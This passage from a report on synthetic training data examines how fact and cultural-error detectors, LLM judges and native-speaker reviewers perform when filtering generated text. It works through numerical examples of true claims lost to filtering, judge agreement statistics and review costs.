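AUROC scores need a further assumption before they can go into this calculation. If the detector's scores for true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% while wrongly flagging 10% has an AUROC of about 0.93. The next table sets each detector to catch 8,000 of the 10,000 false claims and shows roughly how many true claims it would delete as well:

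| Detector | AUROC | True claims deleted | False share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on supplied responses | 0.952 | 5,900 | 2.3% |
| Semantic entropy, average in 2024 | 0.790 | 34,400 | 3.5% |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3 8B on SQuAD | 0.705 | 47,900 | 4.5% |
| Probe direction moved to the model's own answers | 0.477 | 74,000 | 11.1% |

The developer would lose more than half of the true claims by filtering with semantic entropy on Llama 3 8B. Filtering with the last detector would leave less text, and it would be slightly less accurate than the original.

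Deleting every record that contains a flagged claim wastes much more text than deleting only the flagged claims. Suppose each record contains ten claims and the errors are independent. With the detector from the first example, an entirely true record has only a 35% chance of passing without a flag, and the filter deletes 84% of all records. About 22% of the records it keeps still contain at least one false claim. Deleting only the flagged claims leaves gaps, however, and a model that rewrites the record to close them can introduce new errors.

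A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. Two independent detectors, each as good as the one in the first example, would leave 73,300 claims, of which 400 (about 0.5%) would be false, and would delete 17,100 true ones. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. For instance, a claim checker that gives confident verdicts from memory will miss some of the same errors as a consistency check.

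The detector probably flags true claims about little-known places more often than other true claims, because searches find no evidence for them and a model's answers about them vary. Suppose 5,000 of the 90,000 true claims concern such places, and the detector flags 60% of them but only 7% of the rest. Deleting the flagged claims still removes about 9,000 true claims in total, so the overall figures stay about the same, but the dataset loses most of its accurate material about those places.

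### When only a sample can be checked

Checking every claim is often too expensive. If UPDESH's 9.5 million records were like the responses in the EAVer tests, SAFE would need about a billion web searches to check them and EAVer about 30 million.

Filtering only a sample barely reduces the share of false claims in the whole dataset. If the developer in the first example runs the detector on 5,000 randomly chosen claims, it deletes about 400 false ones and 450 true ones. Of the claims that remain in the full dataset, 9.7% are false.

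What a random sample can do is estimate the error rate. The detector flags about 850 of the 5,000 claims, or 17%, but this is not the share of false claims, because some flags are wrong and some errors go unflagged. If s is the flagged share, the estimate is

r = (s − m) / (c − m) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

Chance adds a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The estimate can be further off if the detector performs differently on this text than on the benchmark. If it catches only 60% of the errors in this text, it will flag 15% of the sample, and the formula will give 7.1% instead of 10%. A developer working in Sepedi who used figures for c and m measured in English would probably make this kind of mistake. Developers can avoid it by having people label a few hundred claims in the right language and on the right subjects, and measuring the detector against those.

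A developer who can carefully check only 5,000 of 100,000 claims can find more false ones by first running a quick detector on the whole dataset. A random 5,000 contain about 500 false claims, while 5,000 of the 17,000 that the detector flags should contain about 2,350. Removing those lowers the false share of the dataset to 7.8%, compared with 9.5% for the random selection. The developer still needs to check a random sample of the unflagged claims, because they include 2,000 false ones that the detector missed.

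Errors also tend to cluster by subject, as the tests of numeric answers and dates showed, so a small sample can reveal where the teacher is unreliable. Suppose 5,000 of the claims are crop statistics, and 48% of those are false, compared with 8% of everything else. Checking 100 claims from each subject would show the difference clearly. The developer could then drop the crop statistics or have the teacher rewrite them from an official table.

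## Detecting cultural errors in generated data

A claim about crop yields can be checked against an official table, but customs often allow more than one right answer. In Peru, according to an etiquette note reprinted in *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026), friends and relatives typically visit one another unannounced, although people consider it polite to arrange a visit in advance. A generated story set there can therefore accurately show an aunt arriving without warning or telephoning first. A detector that has learned one of these habits as the rule will flag a story that follows the other.

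Clichés are hard to detect because they can be true. A story about a boat on Kerala's backwaters is a problem only when thousands of other stories also feature one, so a detector that checks one record at a time can't find the repetition. Errors about less familiar customs are hard to detect, as in fact checking, because often nobody has written the customs down.

### What a test should measure

Most tests of cultural awareness ask a model for facts about particular places. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that stored knowledge is the wrong thing to test. They define culture so broadly that almost any group can have one, including dog lovers in Albuquerque. No test could cover so many cultures, and all of them change. A model could answer every question in a test correctly and still be useless to a community the test left out.

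Saha and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two pairs of friends send each other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of the people on one island. When a new castaway arrives and asks for a friend on the other side, the octopus knows nothing about what those two have shared, and its usual replies will soon sound wrong. Its best strategy is to notice that the newcomer is different, reconnect the cable and listen. Saha and colleagues want AI systems to have the equivalent skill, which they call meta-cultural competence. A system with this skill can judge reasonably well how much a practice varies between groups, explain its own assumptions to a user and ask about the user's.

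This would change what a test asks. Take the question of which side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so if the question names no country, the correct answer is uncertain, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Once the question names a country, the entropy should fall to zero. Saha and colleagues measure whether a model's uncertainty falls in the same way:

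Δ = average over countries c of [H(no country) − H(c)]

H is the entropy of the model's answer. A positive Δ means that naming the country made the model more certain, whether or not its answer was right.

One experiment tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about five countries. Naming the country made the model more certain on 48% of the questions for India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. These differences had little to do with the model's accuracy, since it answered 44% of the questions about Iran correctly and only 36% of those about the United States. The experiment is only an illustration, as its designers acknowledge, because it used one small model and 25 questions.

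The objection applies more to detectors than to the records they check. A record about Onam makes claims about a named place, where they are either right or wrong, and it leaves no opportunity to ask the reader questions. But a detector needs to distinguish false descriptions of customs from those it lacks the information to judge. A test containing only questions with known answers gives no credit for making that distinction.

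### A detector trained on cultural errors

ExCAM is a language model that Leiter and colleagues fine-tuned to find, rate and explain cultural errors. Its training and test data come from nine existing benchmarks, which cover everyday knowledge, exam questions, etiquette, survey opinions and irony. The researchers rewrote every item as an instruction and an output. They treated 18,800 of these samples as error-free because people had checked the original benchmarks.

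For 12,200 of the samples with errors, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, usually from the benchmark's own options. One wrong answer was Christmas as the most important family holiday in China. For the other 8,300, they had Qwen3.5-122B rewrite a good text to include a believable cultural error.

From these samples, ExCAM learned to write an error report. The report marks the wrong words, names the type of error, rates each error as minor or major, and explains what is wrong. A simple sum then turns the report into a score, with −5 for each major error and −1 for each minor one. Suppose it rated the brass key in the invented Onam reply as a major error, and the wrong year of statehood and the brochure scenery as minor ones:

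score = −5 − 1 − 1 = −7

If the report lists no errors, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence in its report.

The severity ratings are not very reliable. When people checked 100 of the generated errors, they accepted the label "major" in 38 of 40 cases but "minor" in only 31 of 60. Somebody who thought the brochure scenery was a major error would score the Onam reply −11. Leiter and colleagues therefore focus on whether ExCAM can distinguish samples that contain errors from those that don't.

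The best version of ExCAM, built on Gemma 3 27B, was right on 79.8% of the test samples, compared with about half for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1, it scored 0.591. Gemma scored 0.311 without the extra training, and Phi-4, the best of the other models without that training, scored 0.351. In a separate comparison on 900 samples, ExCAM beat GPT-5 by more than 10%. It was significantly better on six of the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5 was ahead only on CaLMQA, a set of long answers in many languages.

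Some of that margin probably comes from ExCAM having learned what counts as an error in this dataset. In the irony benchmark, for instance, the researchers created errors by swapping "ironic" and "not ironic". GPT-5 did not treat these as cultural errors, and many people wouldn't either.

In a fairer, leave-one-out test, the researchers trained new versions of ExCAM on eight of the nine benchmarks and tested them on the one left out, omitting each benchmark in turn. The new versions significantly beat their own untrained base model on six benchmarks and every untrained model on four. On irony they did no better than guessing. ExCAM has therefore learned something general about cultural errors, though less than its headline accuracy suggests.

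More seriously, the artificial errors may not resemble the ones that teacher models make. One item asks for a common school cafeteria food in Greece and offers kimchi, pizza, sandwiches and tea, with sandwiches as the right answer. Kimchi is an easy error to spot, and a model writing about Greece would be unlikely to make it. Pizza may not be an error. The generated errors are subtler. People agreed that nearly all of them were real, but ExCAM caught only 67% of those in a sample of 90.

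The data also seem to contain few of the clichés that readers in India complained about, such as filter coffee in every South Indian household. If anything, clichés are more likely to appear among the error-free samples, because people checking the data will usually accept a widely repeated statement about a culture. The stories that local readers marked for TALES would make a much better test than these data.

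ExCAM also depends on a disputed idea of what a cultural error is. When a model answers a survey question as somebody from a particular country, ExCAM treats that country's most common answer as correct. In one example, the most common answer in Malaysia is "Not too well", so ExCAM counts "Not well at all" as an error, although some Malaysians gave that answer. Leiter and colleagues warn that this may bias ExCAM towards majority opinion. A developer who used it to filter generated Malaysian characters could end up with only those who give the majority answer.

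### Looking up the details

*MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wikidata database to look up the things a text mentions, rather than asking a model to judge the text. For each prompt, a model first writes 500 short texts, such as 50-word descriptions of a person from Spain having dinner. GPT-4o-mini then picks out the dishes, and a program matches each one to a Wikidata entry by its name or any alternative name.

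Names can be ambiguous, since "lemon" is both a fruit and the title of a film. To choose between them, the program follows each entry's links up to broader categories and keeps one that leads to food. The entry usually has names in many languages and often gives a country of origin, so the researchers can compare texts in Hindi and English without translating either. They calculate four measures:

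| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Average level of detail, with "Kung Pao chicken" above "stir-fry" |
| Diversity | Number of different items |
| Specificity | Share of items that belong to the country in the prompt |
| Consensus | Items that texts in two languages share, divided by all the items in either |

If Hindi texts about dinner in India mention four dishes and English texts mention three, with two in common, the consensus is two out of five distinct dishes, or 0.4. The larger models averaged about 0.2. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because the Hindi texts may include local dishes that the English ones leave out.

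Diversity is the most useful of these measures for finding clichés, because it is measured across a whole collection of texts. When one model wrote in English about Americans and books, it mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. A detector that checked each text separately would have found nothing wrong.

MAKIEval can't detect violations of custom, however. The TALES story with chicken tikka stalls near the Golden Temple would score well on specificity, since the dish is Indian. MAKIEval also measures specificity by country, so it could catch a Korean character in a kimono but not a household in Kolkata with the wrong name for its floor decorations. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to concrete things such as food, clothes and music, and exclude values and other abstract parts of culture. They also had to drop Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote text in those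 languages that was too poor to measure much.

### Splitting answers into units

An answer to a cultural question often mixes accurate statements with mistakes, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which are which. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, split answers into atomic claims about a culture, which they call cultural knowledge units. They group existing statements about customs by topic and have a language model write a question and a reference answer for each topic. The model they want to improve answers the same question. They then split both answers into units and check whether the model's answer contains, omits or contradicts each unit of the reference answer.

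Two scores summarise the comparison. Precision is the share of the model's units that match something in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's units that the model's answer covers. They combine in the usual F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model makes four claims about Onam, three of which match a reference with six claims. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.6. Feng and colleagues treat an answer that scores below 0.7 as wrong enough to learn from. They also add three easy units to each answer, naming the cultural group, its language and the topic. If all three match, precision in this example rises to 6/7, recall to 6/9 and F1 to 0.75, so the answer passes even though its claims about Onam haven't changed.

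The comparison seems to find real gaps in knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 rose from 64.5 to 72.9 (out of 100) after training that included criticism based on its own missing and mistaken units, compared with 68.6 without the criticism. A language model wrote the reference answers for that test too, so Llama may partly have learned to write like the reference. But its score for West Java on BLEnD, where people wrote the answers, also rose from 12.4 to 20.1.

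Precision is an unreliable filter when the reference is incomplete. The fourth claim about Onam should lower the precision if it is the invented brass key, but a real custom from one village would lower it by the same amount if the reference omits it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method still struggles to capture detailed cultural knowledge for low-resource languages.

### How well LLM judges agree with native speakers

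Developers often use an LLM judge to rate the text instead of these methods. In the UPDESH evaluation, Chitale and colleagues found that the judge's ratings matched those of native speakers 96–98% of the time for toxicity, but only 45–60% of the time for qualities such as fluency and whether a speaker stayed in character. However, toxic text was rare. People who manually checked 500 samples flagged only one as problematic, so a judge that approved everything would have matched their ratings 99.8% of the time.

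*LuxIT*, a dataset of 227,507 instructions and answers in Luxembourgish, shows the same problem more clearly. Luxembourgish has about 600,000 speakers. Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *LuxIT*, had DeepSeek-R1 write the pairs from news and Wikipedia articles, and GPT-5-mini rate each one from 1 to 3 on four qualities. Three native speakers rated 100 of the pairs on the same scale. To correct for lucky agreement, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

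κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs with the same rating and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Solving the formula for p_e gives the chance column below.

| Quality | Same rating | Expected by chance | Kappa | Speakers' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
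| Language | 57% | 51% | 0.121 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Factual accuracy | 45% | 48% | −0.058 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Following the instruction | 83% | 78% | 0.224 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Helpfulness | 51% | 47% | 0.076 | 2.29 | 2.74 |

Even the 83% is only five percentage points better than chance. The judge was too generous about helpfulness and stricter than the native speakers about facts. It kept 92.6% of the dataset, while the native speakers' ratings would have kept 69% of their sample. It most often rejected pairs for factual accuracy, the quality on which it agreed with the native speakers least.

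The native speakers are also an imperfect standard. They agreed only modestly with one another about language and no better than chance about facts. Valline and colleagues had told them to rate each pair without seeing the source article, so they could hardly have checked the facts. Poor agreement with a judge therefore partly reflects how hard the question was to answer from the text alone.

LLM judges don't make the same mistakes in every language, so a developer can't simply adjust for a known bias. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares scores from GPT-5.2 and native speakers on 100 samples of teaching material in ten African languages. The native speakers gave higher scores on most measures, including linguistic accuracy, which suggests that the judge undervalued some good text. For Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource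 Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.46 between judges and native speakers on grammar. On whether the text was proper Bashkir, the correlation was 0.16, which could be due to chance. On that measure, the judges ranked GPT-2 above a much larger, more recent model, while native speakers preferred the larger model.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and its prompting strategy separately for each language. For most small languages, developers will have to do this themselves. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges on text in several languages. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight of those papers, and six of the eight focused mainly on South Asia.

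### Stereotypes and style

A judge that can't reliably tell whether text is good Bashkir might still recognise a stereotype. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking four models whether each of 728 short statements was a recognised stereotype in a given country. Earlier researchers had labelled the statements by where people recognise them as stereotypes. For example, people in the United States recognise the claim that Mexicans are lazy as a stereotype, but people in the Netherlands and China do not.

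All four models answered "yes" far too often. With prompts in English, GPT-5.2 correctly answered "no" for only 13% of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes in the United States. Mistral 7B did best, at 20.5%. Its score rose to 27.7% with the same prompt in Dutch and 42.2% in Chinese, although the question was still about the United States. GPT-5.2 scored 17.2% in Dutch and 7.7% in Chinese.

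When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that it tended to be generic in English but more often took the country into account in Dutch. They suspect that safety training makes models respond cautiously to any harsh statement about a group, especially in English. The evidence is mixed, since versions of the models without instruction training did better in English but worse in Dutch and Chinese.

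This test is more demanding than most filtering tasks. Every statement in it is a stereotype somewhere, so a developer may be happy to delete them all. The result matters more as evidence of whether a model considers the country a statement is about. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every country is responding to the wording, and it may well respond the same way to a true but unusual statement about a community.

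Some cultural errors occur in text that makes no claim, such as a film title. The film *Sleepless in Seattle* is called "Sleepless Night in Seattle" in mainland China and "The Sky of Destiny" in Hong Kong. *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell which of the two places film titles and advertising slogans came from. People correctly identified the origin of 90% of the titles and 93% of the slogans, while the best models reached 80% and 83%. SenseChat-5-Cantonese, a model made for Cantonese, identified all the mainland slogans but only 16% of the Hong Kong ones, because it assigned nearly everything to the mainland.

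For Hong Kong texts, the models relied mainly on individual words and much less on how a phrase was built. A teacher model could therefore add Cantonese words to a mainland-style slogan, and a judge model with the same weakness would accept it, even though a reader in Hong Kong would probably find it odd.

### What a filter would delete

A cultural filter can make the most mistakes on the text that a dataset needs most. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that ExCAM can't judge knowledge that its underlying model lacks and can't infer. In their tests on errors made from wrong answers, ExCAM wrongly flagged 13% of the error-free samples. The rate is probably higher for unfamiliar subjects, as with fact checking.

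Suppose a developer has 10,000 accurate passages about Kerala, of which 1,000 describe customs that few outsiders know and the rest cover well-known subjects. If we assume the filter wrongly flags 58% of the passages on little-known customs and 8% of the rest, the overall rate is the same 13%.

| | Well-known subjects | Little-known customs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate passages | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 720 | 580 |
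| Left after deletion | 8,280 | 420 |

After filtering, the share of stories about little-known customs falls from 10% to less than 5%. Most stories about the backwaters pass the filter because each is accurate and familiar. A student model trained on the filtered text would therefore describe Kerala in a more stereotyped way than one trained on the unfiltered text.

Adding a stricter judge would make this worse if it is biased against the same passages. Loosening the filter would save some of the customs but also let through more inventions like the brass key, which is just as unfamiliar as a real village custom. Telling the two apart requires cultural knowledge that the filter lacks at either setting.

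### What native speakers can review

Native speakers can supply some of that knowledge, but paying them is expensive. Chitale and colleagues paid reviewers $2 per data point, which they describe as well above the usual rate. If a data point is one record, their review of 2,000 records cost about $4,000, and reviewing all 9.5 million once would cost $19 million. The human check of 100 samples from ExCAM's data cost about €340. Most samples had three readers, and each reader spent about four to six hours on the task.

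Reviewers can do more good by checking the passages that the filter flags, so that the developer deletes only those with errors. Suppose the Kerala dataset also contains 1,000 passages with cultural errors, and the filter catches 72% of them, as ExCAM did with errors made from wrong answers. It then flags 2,020 passages, of which 720 contain errors. At $2 each, reviewing the flagged passages costs about $4,000, compared with $22,000 for the whole dataset. If the reviewers judge every passage correctly, the developer keeps all 10,000 accurate ones, including the 580 customs that the filter would have removed. The 280 errors that the filter missed make up 2.7% of the remaining passages, whereas they would make up 3.1% if the developer deleted every flagged passage.

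Real reviewers will be less accurate, particularly about places they don't know. UPDESH's 15 reviewers were native speakers from eight Indian states, all with university degrees. A graduate in Kochi might never have heard of a harvest custom in a village 200 kilometres away and could reject it as confidently as the filter did. The reviewers of ExCAM's data could answer "don't know", but only after searching reliable online sources, which don't help with a custom that nobody has described online. It would be better to send such passages to somebody who lives near the village, and not to mark them wrong until that person has read them.

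Clichés need a different kind of review, because no single passage will look wrong. A developer could ask one resident of Kochi to read fifty passages about the city in one sitting, then say what they have in common and what they leave out. The reader might well notice, for example, that nobody in them takes the metro. At $2 a passage, this review would cost $100.
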